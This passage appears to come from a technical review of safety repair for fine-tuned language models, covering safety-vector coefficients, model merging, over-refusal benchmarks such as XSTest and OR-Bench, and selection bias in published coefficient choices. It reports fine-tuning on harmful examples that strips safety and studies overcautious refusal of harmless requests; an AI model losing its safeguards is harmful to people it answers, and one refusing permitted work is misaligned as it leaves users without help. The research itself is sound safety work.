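Coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2 restored safety with little loss of task accuracy, but this range doesn't carry over to other methods. The learning rate multiplies the coefficient, so halving the learning rate would shift the range to between 1.6 and 2.4.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any coefficient, when they repaired models by ordinary training on safety examples. One example was enough to bring harmful compliance back to its level before fine-tuning. Adding more examples, much like raising γ further, reduced harmful compliance very little, while task performance began to drop noticeably and kept falling.

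Their results also show that the floor differs between models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, each of the three models in the table complied with more than 95% of harmful requests. All three then received the same one-example repair.

| Model | Aligned | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
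| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repaired models ended up slightly safer than the aligned ones, but Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six. Raising a coefficient further to try to bring Mistral's harmful compliance to zero might reduce task accuracy while making the model only slightly safer.

### Two coefficients at once

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, study a related problem in which safety and task skill have separate coefficients. They compute task vectors for a safety-trained instruct model and a maths model, both built on the same pretrained Mistral-7B. They keep only the entries that are important in both the pretrained and the trained model, and drop those that matter to both safety and maths. They then multiply each vector by its coefficient and add both to the pretrained model.

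With the safety factor at 0.7 or more, the merged model gave few harmful answers but did worse at maths. Raising the maths factor improved accuracy but brought back some of the harmful answers. At the setting Ma and colleagues mark as balanced, the model had a harmful-compliance rate of 11% and solved 49.7% of GSM8K.

| Model | Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
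| Maths model | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Merged, balanced setting | 11% | 49.7% |

The merged model is far safer than either of the models it combines, which a simple trade-off between the two wouldn't produce. On maths, it does no better than the instruct model, so it has lost the specialist's whole advantage. If the purpose was to make the maths model safe, "balanced" is too favourable a description of this setting.

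Turning off the step that drops shared entries reversed the outcome, raising maths accuracy to 72.9% and harmful compliance to 63%. The choice of which entries to merge therefore changed the results at least as much as the scaling factors did, so a sweep of the factors alone covers only part of the possible results.

Low harmful compliance can also mean that a merge has broken the model. Ma and colleagues give no safety scores for several merges made with other methods, because the models could no longer follow instructions. Such a model rarely gives usable answers to any question, harmful or not. A compliance rate near zero at a high coefficient therefore needs checking, and reading twenty or thirty of the answers would usually show whether the model is broken.

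### The narrow safety basin

A small step in the weights can change safety a lot while barely affecting task accuracy. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, describing safe models as lying in a "narrow safety basin", a region of weight space that is long in one direction and very thin in others.

Its long axis is the alignment direction, which the researchers computed by subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. They found harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful examples, then moved models along each direction and recorded how far each model could go before it became unsafe.

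| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The safety vector of Bhardwaj and colleagues is the aligned model minus a copy trained on harmful answers, so it should lie along the harmful direction, where the basin is thin. If so, a modest γ has a large effect because the model only has to move a short distance to re-enter the basin. But too large a γ might push the model through the basin and out the other side. The tolerances reported by Yang and colleagues don't show whether this would happen, because they give a single distance for each direction and don't separate movement towards harm from movement away from it.

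Yang and colleagues also measured the angles between the alignment direction and the harmful directions in Llama-2-7B. The cosine averaged 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. A cosine of 0 means a right angle. They treat the lower figure as a sign that alignment gives the weights a special structure. That inference seems weak, because both figures are within half a degree of a right angle.

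A safety vector made from the pretrained model and one made from a harmful copy point in almost unrelated directions, so a coefficient that works for one can't be used to choose a coefficient for the other, even after correcting for length. For this reason, the safety factor of Ma and colleagues, which multiplies a difference from pretrained weights, can't be substituted for γ.

Yang and colleagues use the basin to prevent damage during fine-tuning instead of repairing it later. They add a penalty to the training objective for movement at right angles to the alignment direction. They tested this on news classification, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. Averaged over training sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, the penalty reduced harmful compliance from 14.8% to 3.2%, and accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.5%. Harmful compliance stayed high when they instead penalised movement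 along the alignment direction.

The penalty has its own coefficient, which also worked over a wide range. Values between 0.1 and 10 reduced harm while task accuracy stayed roughly stable, but accuracy dropped above 10.

For cases where the pretrained weights aren't available, they tried a version that penalises movement along harmful directions found from harmful data. It reduced harmful compliance only to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the damage lies outside those directions. A safety vector built from a harmful copy might miss the same damage, in which case raising γ wouldn't undo it. This is only an inference, because preventing damage during training and undoing it afterwards are different operations.

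### When the repair increases harm

In at least one case, a safety vector made a model less safe. Wu and colleagues applied RESTA to three Llama-3 models that others had trained for code, maths and medicine. Average harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 2.0% in the coding model and from 47.1% to 4.2% in the maths model, but it rose from 8.3% to 23.3% in the medical model. The medical model's compliance fell from 22.3% to 10.8% on one set of questions but rose from 11.8% to 42.5% on another.

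The medical model rarely complied with harmful requests to begin with, so its k may have been small and the repair may have overshot. But a single k can't explain why the same repair helped on one set of questions and hurt on another. The model's safety on different topics may depend on different directions in the weights, so a vector that restores safety on one topic could weaken it on another.

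Wu and colleagues set γ indirectly. Before their layer-by-layer adjustment, they scale the safety vector to a fixed share of the length of the fine-tuning change, 10% by default. With the full method, the medical model's average harmful compliance fell to 0.9%. The share still has to be chosen, and the coding model's scores fell as the share increased.

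## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Repairing a model's safety can make it refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. This is one of the main drawbacks of a repair, but a plot of harmful compliance against task accuracy can fail to show it, because task accuracy may not drop.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded a clear case of this in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, although they used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every conversation) rather than a weight edit. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without Llama-2's default safety instruction.

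| Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Over-refusal on difficult harmless prompts | 72.7% | 99.3% |

The instruction made the model refuse nearly all the difficult harmless prompts. Someone who plotted harmful compliance against MMLU would miss this and conclude that the model had become safer with almost no loss of usefulness. ARC-Challenge scores would have given some indication of the problem, so the choice of task test matters, but neither test measures refusals directly.

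### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful counterparts with small changes in wording, such as killing a person instead of a process. These are used to identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

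They sorted the answers by hand into three groups. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. An answer that declines, or only suggests an alternative, is a full refusal. A partial refusal mixes refusal and compliance, for instance by calling it unsafe to "kill time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

They also tried two automatic methods on the same answers. One searches for opening phrases such as "I cannot", and the other uses GPT-4 to apply the three labels. The table gives over-refusal rates on the 250 harmless questions, counting both full and partial refusals.

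| Model | Labels by hand | Phrase matching | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no system prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |

All three methods rank the models in the same order, but their rates differ by up to about a factor of two. Two papers could therefore report over-refusal rates of 16% and 30% for the same answers. Much of the difference comes from partial refusals, most of which GPT-4 missed. Phrase matching can also mistake answers for refusals. It counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry".

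XSTest is small and has become easy for some models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly. They built a much larger set automatically. Mixtral, a lightly safeguarded model, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed.

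OR-Bench also has a Hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had each refused. Another set of 600 harmful prompts serves as a check. To detect refusals, Cui and colleagues used phrase matching on the full set and GPT-4 on the two smaller ones. On samples from two models, the methods differed by 2.4% and 1.2%.

Some OR-Bench prompts are probably harmful. The voting models passed 96% of the harmless prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The proportion is probably higher in the Hard subset, because selecting prompts that several models refused also selects the ones they were right to refuse. A good model would therefore refuse some of the prompts in that subset.

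### Adding over-refusal to a sweep

The simplest approach is to give the model the same harmless prompts at every γ, with random sampling turned off, and label all the answers by the same method. The sweep should include γ = 0 and the aligned model. Many aligned models already over-refuse, and a successful repair may restore this over-refusal along with the useful refusals. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 85.2% of a sample from OR-Bench-Hard.

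Phrase matching takes little enough compute to use across a whole sweep, but a large γ may change how the model words its refusals, so the person running the sweep should read some answers at the smallest and largest values of γ. They should look especially for garbled answers, which contain no refusal phrase and so can make a broken model seem to have no over-refusal as well as no harmful compliance.

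With 250 prompts and an over-refusal rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points either way. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.9 points. Comparing two coefficients on the same prompts gives a more precise result, because only the prompts where the behaviour changed matter. For example, if raising γ from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the model refuse 12 harmless prompts it used to answer and answer 4 it used to refuse, the over-refusal rate rises by 8 prompts in 250, or 3.2 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a real increase is only suggestive.

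General test sets may also miss the requests that matter most for a specialised model. A medical model needs to be tested on harmless questions about overdoses and poisons, and a coding model on questions about terminating processes and testing passwords. A developer who includes these prompts in the sweep can set a limit on over-refusal when choosing γ.

### Safety Arithmetic on XSTest

Hazra and colleagues tested their repair on XSTest and found that over-refusal mostly fell. The percentages they report all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 230.

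| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.8% (41 prompts) | 8.7% (20) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.2% (12) | 5.7% (13) |
| WizardMath | 6.1% (14) | 2.6% (6) |
| LlamaMath | 10.4% (24) | 7.4% (17) |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 7.4% (17) | 5.7% (13) |
| Llama-2 with an edited fact | 16.1% (37) | 16.1% (37) |

Mistral's rise of one prompt is almost no evidence of a change, but Llama-2's fall of 21 prompts is harder to dismiss. Llama-2's harmful compliance on AdvBench also fell, from 19.8% to 6.2%, so the repaired model made fewer mistakes on both harmless and harmful requests.

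The total of 230 is unexpected, since XSTest has 250 harmless questions. Hazra and colleagues define their rate as the share of "full compliance questions" that the model declines. In the original XSTest labels, GPT-4 fully complied with 229 harmless questions and one harmful one, so they may have used those 230. If they did, they left out the harmless questions that GPT-4 refused, and the true over-refusal rates could be higher.

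The fall can't be attributed to the weight coefficient alone, because the XSTest results cover only the full method, with both stages together. That method uses a γ between 2 and 3 and also steers the model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text). The results also come from one setting per model, so they don't show whether over-refusal would rise at a larger γ.

### Adding a refusal vector

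Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, measured over-refusal after adding a weight vector without any steering. They trained Llama-2-7B on 275,464 general instructions, after removing the refusals that simple rules could find. They separately trained the same pretrained model on 66,161 potentially harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. They subtracted the pretrained weights from this second model's weights to get a safety vector, then multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the general model's weights.

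This differs from the repair of Bhardwaj and colleagues because the vector comes from training on refusals alone and the general model had little safety to restore. It is still a direct test of how adding a safety vector affects responses to harmless requests. The alternatives were to retrain from scratch on a mixture of both datasets or to continue training the general model on the refusals.

| Model | Safety score (higher is better) | Over-refusal on XSTest | Average general score |
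|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 50.3 | 0.8% | 49.9 |
| Safety vector, lower coefficient | 86.8 | 7.2% | 51.3 |
| Safety vector, γ = 0.24 | 89.3 | 10.0% | 50.3 |
| Retraining on the mixture | 93.2 | 40.4% | 50.6 |
| Continued training on refusals | 100.0 | 85.2% | 29.9 |

The safety score averages results on two sets of harmful prompts and a test of toxic output. Some of the published over-refusal figures are compliance rates and others appear to be refusal rates, so the table converts them all to refusal rates.

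At γ = 0.24, the model refused 25 of the 250 harmless questions, up from 2 before the merge, while its average general score rose slightly. A plot of safety against general skills would show the improvement but not the added refusals. Merging still caused far less over-refusal than the two kinds of training, but the trained models also had higher safety scores.

The lower coefficient was probably 0.2, the only value below 0.24 among the five that Morrison and colleagues list for their comparable science experiment. Raising the coefficient from zero to this value added 36.5 points to the safety score and 6.4 points to over-refusal. The small further increase to 0.24 added only 2.5 points of safety but another 2.8 points of over-refusal. The 2.8-point increase is uncertain because it represents just seven questions, but it fits the pattern in which the first part of a repair adds the least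 over-refusal for each point of safety gained.

The average general score can also mask losses on individual tests. When Morrison and colleagues chose the coefficient that did best on safety and general skills together, the average barely moved, from 49.9 to 49.8, but scores fell on four of its five tests. The score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended requests, dropped from 74.3 to 62.9. A rise from 48.3 to 65.7 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, offset the losses. Without TruthfulQA, the average would have fallen from 50.3 to 45.9.

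### An analogy from activation vectors

A model may score higher on TruthfulQA by refusing more often. Wang and colleagues found that pushing Llama-2-7B-Chat towards refusal raised its score from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, and their reading of the answers suggested that more cautious models do better on the test. Llama-2's score also rose, from 45.1 to 61.5, after the repair by Hazra and colleagues. A higher TruthfulQA score after a safety repair is therefore poor evidence that the model has become more useful.

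Wang and colleagues got this result by testing a grid of two coefficients applied to activations. It is only an analogy for γ, but it tracks one model as the push towards refusal grows. They first computed a refusal vector, the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The first coefficient sets how much of this vector they add.

They also computed a false-refusal vector in the same way, using harmless prompts that sound harmful, and removed it from the activations. This vector overlaps with the refusal vector, so removing it unchanged also weakens the refusals that the model should keep. The second coefficient sets how much of the overlap they subtract from the false-refusal vector before removing it.

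With the first coefficient at 0.2 or more and the second at 0.6 or more, the model answered few harmful requests, but it also answered few of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. It did worse on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and predicting ordinary text. Raising γ might have a similar effect, since it also pushes a single model towards refusal, but the thresholds above don't apply to γ because a safety vector changes weights throughout the model and may contain much more than a tendency to refuse.

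Removing the false-refusal vector without adding the other vector worked much better. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 85.2% to 34.4%, while harmful compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4% and MMLU accuracy fell from 47.6% to 47.2%. At least in this model, refusals of harmless requests are partly separable from refusals of harmful ones. A sweep of one coefficient on one safety vector could miss a repair that adjusts them separately.

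### Why comparisons between models don't settle the matter

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, they found a correlation of −0.032 between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect trade-off. This seems to support the view that the two are unrelated, in which case there would be less reason to worry about raising γ.

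| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

A model can do well on both measures, as Qwen does in the table, or badly on both, as Airavata does. But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is more than three times that of any other model. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, which is a moderate trade-off, though 20 models are too few to be confident of it.

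Cui and colleagues found a much stronger relationship than Al Hasan and Biswas did. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Using ranks limits the influence of a single extreme model. Cui and colleagues also used the Hard subset and counted refusals of harmful prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model in their study could count as safe even if it responded to a harmful prompt without refusing. The 0.89 correlation seems the better guide to whether models that refuse more do so indiscriminately.

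Neither correlation shows how one model changes as γ rises, because both compare models with different training data and different abilities to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A sweep instead starts from one model and moves it along one direction. Suppose model A refuses 2% of harmless requests and answers 5% of harmful ones, while model B, which is worse at telling the two apart, refuses 10% and answers 25%. Across the two models, more over-refusal goes with more harmful compliance. Yet a repair could move A to 6% and 2%, and B to 20% and 10%, so that each model refuses more harmless requests but answers fewer harmful ones. Detecting this trade-off in a given model requires a sweep of that model.

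In the audit, two judge models from different families gave over-refusal rates that correlated at 0.990 across models and test sets, compared with 0.356 for harmful compliance. Over-refusal may therefore be easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance, provided the judges use the same definition.

The audit's XSTest refusal rates need correcting before they are compared with those in other papers. The rates are consistent with a denominator of 450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided the number of harmless questions refused by all 450 questions, harmless and harmful. If so, Llama-3-8B's 4.2% represents 19 refusals, or 7.6% of the 250 harmless questions.

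### Curves that leave over-refusal out

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, report safety and domain scores but no over-refusal rate. They calculate how the weights of a medical or financial model and those of the aligned model differ from pretrained Llama-3-8B, then add both differences to the pretrained weights. In medicine, the share of safe answers to the 3,021 BeaverTails test prompts rose from 67.8% to 99.7%, while the average medical score stayed at 61.3–61.4%.

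The merged model could have kept its medical knowledge and learned to recognise harmful requests, or it could have become reluctant to discuss anything that sounds dangerous. The two scores would look much the same in either case. In one example, the models were asked how to make a walkway slippery. The medical model gave instructions, and the merged model warned that slippery walkways cause falls. A safety judge would approve of the warning, but it might not help someone designing a slip-resistance test.

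Thakkar and colleagues also tried smaller weights on the two differences and found that a weight of 1 on each worked best. They compared the weights only on safety and domain performance, so a lower weight might be better for a model that has to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The curves of Bhardwaj and colleagues and of Farn and colleagues have the same gap, because they plot harmful compliance and task performance but not refusals of harmless requests. Bhardwaj and colleagues' curves can't show how many harmless requests the model began to refuse as γ rose. Farn and colleagues' smooth fronts from weight averaging can't show whether a λ that makes the model safer also brings back the aligned model's unnecessary refusals.

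## How published papers chose their coefficients

Researchers who try several coefficients on a set of harmful prompts and report the lowest harmful-compliance rate they measured will usually understate the true rate, because the lowest result tends to be partly luck. The standard precaution is to choose the coefficient on one set of data (the selection set) and measure the result on another (the test set).

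Of six groups that edited models by weight arithmetic, two say they chose their coefficients on separate data. Three don't fully explain their choice or don't explain it at all, and one says it tuned on its test data.

### Choosing on separate data

Ilharco and colleagues chose their scaling coefficients "using held-out validation sets". When they edited image models to forget a classification task, they tried 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and used the highest one that kept at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test.

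The published scores fit this rule. One model scored 63.4% on ImageNet before the edits, so its floor was 60.2%, and its edited versions averaged 60.9%. Another model had a floor of 64.9%, and its edited versions averaged 65.4%.

The rule doesn't use the score on the task that the model should forget, so the choice of coefficient can't inflate that score by chance. But it assumes that a larger coefficient always removes more of the unwanted behaviour. This assumption can fail in safety repair. For example, RESTA increased the harmfulness of the medical model that Wu and colleagues tested. In such cases, the highest permitted coefficient might be a poor choice.

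Using validation data separate from the test data matters more as the number of candidates grows. Ilharco and colleagues also searched 427 public models for task vectors that would improve four text classifiers, choosing both the model and the coefficient on validation data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. If they had picked the best of 427 equally good candidates on the test data, the winner could have looked about three standard errors better than it was (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score). A half-point gain would then have been weak evidence of any improvement.

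Farn and colleagues also chose λ using separate data, but only task data. It was "selected based on validation set performance". For reasoning and medical dialogue, they held back a tenth of 10,000 training examples, and for tool use a tenth of a smaller set. They describe no such split for code. They justify choosing λ this way by saying that developers usually have task validation data when they deploy a model.

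No harmful prompts entered the choice of λ, so the published harmful-compliance rates contain no selection bias. But safety had no influence on the choice either, and this can be costly. Farn and colleagues applied the same rule to two other ways of averaging: one that first applies DARE to the update, and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line. These are the results for Llama-3 trained on medical dialogue:

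| Model | Similarity to reference replies | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no averaging | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary averaging | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

The three averaged models do almost equally well on the task, but the DARE and SLERP models comply with about 24% of harmful HEx-PHI requests, compared with about 4% for ordinary averaging. This is probably because the rule picked a higher λ for DARE and SLERP, which leaves more of the fine-tuning change in place. DARE keeps the update the same on average, so at the same λ it should behave much like ordinary averaging. On reasoning, the three methods gave similar HEx-PHI rates, between 5.7% and 6.4%. Farn and colleagues don't publish the λ chosen in each case, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right,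 a tiny difference in task score led to the large difference in compliance.

### Fixed and unexplained settings

Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model because it "works stably across tasks". They don't name the data that showed this. Their only published sweep used CATQA, which is also one of their test sets.

Even if they did look at test results, using a single γ for ten models and four sets of questions allows little selection bias, because the value can't be fitted to chance variation in each combination separately. They also didn't choose the safest value in their sweep, where harmful compliance kept falling until γ reached about 1.

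The paper did favour the lower score in one smaller choice, whether to use DARE. It tested every repair with and without DARE, and its introduction gives the CATQA averages with DARE, 12.2% for LoRA and 4.3% for full fine-tuning. Without DARE, the averages were 13.2% and 4.7%. Reporting the lower of two test results is also a form of selection, though here it changes the averages by at most about one percentage point.

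Hazra and colleagues write, "We do not perform any hyperparameter search." (Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as a coefficient, rather than values learned in training.) In an appendix, they report that the strength of the activation steering is always 0.12, while γ "varies between 2 and 3". They call these values "determined empirically", which implies at least a few trial runs, but they don't describe the runs or say which model got which γ. Readers therefore can't reproduce the repairs exactly or tell whether test scores influenced the choice of γ for each model.

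They did compare different values of one setting, the proportion of the harm vector's entries to keep. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates they plotted for the weight edit.

| Entries kept | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 8.5% | 8% | 6% | 7.5% | 9% |

The paper chose 10%, which gave the lowest rate of harmful answers and preserved most of the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The rates at 0% and 10% match Llama-2's published results on DangerousQA before the repair and after the weight edit alone, respectively, so the comparison probably used DangerousQA, which has about 200 questions and is one of the paper's five test sets. If so, the model gave 12 harmful answers at 10%, and 16 and 15 at the coefficients on either side.

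Zhou and colleagues had to choose an entropy threshold, which controls how much of the safety vector their filter keeps, and α, the extra weight on the strongest directions. They state no selection rule or validation set for either. They varied the threshold with α fixed at 1, and varied α with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

Apart from those sweeps, the paper gives its settings only for a comparison of three sizes of Qwen2.5, which used a threshold of 0.9 and an α of 1.5. The 7B model's scores in that comparison match the paper's main results, except that two columns seem to be swapped for one task, so the main Qwen results probably used the same settings. Neither sweep included that pair of values, so the sweeps don't explain the choice. The paper gives no settings for its main Llama-3.1 results.

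Selection probably didn't raise Zhou and colleagues' safety scores much, because their repaired models refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests in the main tests. At a true refusal rate of 99%, the standard error on CATQA's 550 questions is only about 0.4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also used their test sets to check how many calibration examples the filter needs. Results hardly changed between 64 and 512 examples, and they used 128 to match earlier work, not because it scored best.

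### Tuning on the test set

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs LoRA fine-tunes one layer at a time. It first trains a "safe" LoRA update on harmful requests paired with safe answers. For each layer, it then measures how closely the fine-tuning update lines up with a safety direction, computed from the difference between the aligned and pretrained weights. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the layer's update with a weighted average of the fine-tuned and safe updates.

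The method therefore has two main settings, the threshold and the fine-tuned update's share of the average. Raising the threshold changes more layers, which lowers harmful compliance but reduces task accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues judged a threshold of 0.65 best in Qwen-2, 0.7 in Llama-2 and 0.75 in Llama-3.1. They gave the fine-tuned update a share of 0.7 in Qwen-2 and 0.8 in the two Llama models.

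They measured harmful compliance on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, neither of which has separate validation prompts, so, they write, "standard practice is to perform hyperparameter tuning directly on the test set". They attribute the practice to "all prior relevant work", including the methods they compare with their own.

Farn and colleagues chose λ on task validation data, and Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the underlying arithmetic, also used held-out data. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one γ throughout. Hazra and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both published sweeps that apparently used their test sets, but neither group explains all its final settings.

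Djuhera and colleagues tuned the competing methods in their experiments. For SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, they chose the number of examples that gave the safest model. For RESTA, they tested γ from 0.1 to 0.5 and found 0.5 best. For Safe LoRA, they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

The lack of a ready-made split is also a weak reason for tuning on the test set, because anyone can divide a list of prompts, as Djuhera and colleagues later did. The reason doesn't apply to task accuracy, because GSM8K has separate training problems and they could have held some back. Still, it is useful that they tell readers the reported scores also guided the choice of settings, and that they urge the creators of future safety tests to include validation prompts.

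The threshold and the share weren't the only things they chose this way. They trained four versions of each safe model, on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and kept the safest one as measured on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI. Some of these decisions rested on very small differences:

| Safe model | 500 examples: DirectHarm / HEx-PHI | 1,000 examples: DirectHarm / HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.8% / 2.6% | 1.3% / 1.0% |
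| Llama-3.1 | 7.1% / 5.7% | 6.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen-2 | 6.8% / 3.3% | 7.5% / 3.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 5.8% / 3.0% | 6.3% / 3.1% |

For Qwen-2, the version that is safer on one test is less safe on the other. Djuhera and colleagues also used both tests to compare ordinary averaging with DARE and TIES. Ordinary averaging and DARE differed by less than a point in every case, while TIES usually did worse. Each additional comparison makes it more likely that the final score is lower partly by chance.

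Their published plots for the threshold and the share show results on DirectHarm and GSM8K, but not on HEx-PHI. The HEx-PHI scores may have less selection bias as a result, though they did use HEx-PHI to help choose the safe model.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a repaired model truly complies with 8% of harmful requests, and a test contains 400 prompts, the size of DirectHarm. The standard error of the measured rate is

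√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points

Suppose someone tests nine coefficients that all have this true rate. The measured rates will scatter around 8%. If the chance errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the lowest of the nine will on average be 1.49 standard errors below the true rate. The model with that coefficient therefore seems to comply with about 6% of requests, 2 points below its true rate, although it is no safer than the other eight.

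In a real sweep the errors aren't independent, because every coefficient faces the same prompts. If the test happens to contain prompts that are easy to refuse, all nine settings look good. This shared luck doesn't help one setting beat another, so only the remaining part of the error contributes to the bias. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, the bias is

1.49 × 1.36 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.1 points

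The bias grows slowly as the number of settings increases:

| Equally good settings tested | Bias with independent errors | Bias with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 21 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |

The correlation of 0.7 is a plausible guess, and the actual value depends on how the model generates its answers. Djuhera and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. This noise makes the errors less correlated and the bias larger. Farn and colleagues avoided it in their safety tests by always taking the most probable next token.

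The bias is close to its largest when the settings are equally good. If one coefficient is truly much safer than the others, it is chosen for that reason and the bias nearly disappears. The bias is therefore likely to be largest at high coefficients, where harmful compliance has levelled off and neighbouring settings have nearly the same true rate. Djuhera and colleagues chose the best balance between safety and accuracy, which makes the bias in the harmful-compliance rate smaller but introduces some into the accuracy score too.

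The proportion of entries that Hazra and colleagues chose to keep may have scored best largely by chance. Their rates at the five settings average 7.8%, and the rate when they kept 10% of entries is 1.8 points lower. With 200 questions, the lowest of five equally good settings would typically fall 2.2 points below the average if the errors were independent, or 1.2 points below if they had a correlation of 0.7. Trimming the vector does seem to matter. On HarmfulQA, the weight edit left Llama-2 with 9.0% harmful compliance when they kept a tenth of the entries and 24.4% when they kept them all. But there is little evidence that keeping a tenth is better than keeping a twentieth or a fifth.

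A selection bias of one or two points would not change SafeMERGE's main result. In Llama-3.1 trained on GSM8K, harmful compliance on DirectHarm fell from 28.3% to 8.8%, far more than selection could explain. Two of the paper's smaller claims are more sensitive to this bias.

The repaired model's compliance rate was 2.5 points lower than that of the original instruct model, which complied with 11.3% of the same requests. Selection bias favours only the repaired model, because the original has no settings to tune. That bias could account for much of this gap, but it couldn't account for the gap in Qwen-2, where the original complied with 18.2% and the repaired model with 8.2%.

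The second is that the repair improved Llama-3.1's maths, raising accuracy from 78.24% to 78.50%. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that is three or four more correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so choosing settings partly by their GSM8K test scores could easily produce such a gain.

### The check with a 20% selection set

Djuhera and colleagues tested once whether tuning on the full test set causes overfitting, using Llama-3.1 trained on GSM8K. They chose the settings on 20% of the data and measured the result on the remaining 80%. The best threshold was about 0.7, and they describe the scores on the 80% as "statistically consistent" with the main ones. They conclude that tuning on the full test set doesn't cause overfitting.

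The evidence is too thin for that conclusion, because the check covers only one model and one task, and the paper gives no scores for it. The paper also calls the threshold of 0.7 identical to the default from the full data, but elsewhere it gives 0.75 as the best threshold for this model, though this small difference may not matter.

The numbers of prompts are small too. A fifth of HEx-PHI's 330 prompts is 66, so one answer changes the measured rate by 1.5 points. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error is

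√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 66) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

The selection set is too noisy to separate thresholds whose true rates differ by a point or two. The other 264 prompts give a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the bias of roughly 1.1 points that the check would need to detect, so the scores could be "statistically consistent" with or without that bias.

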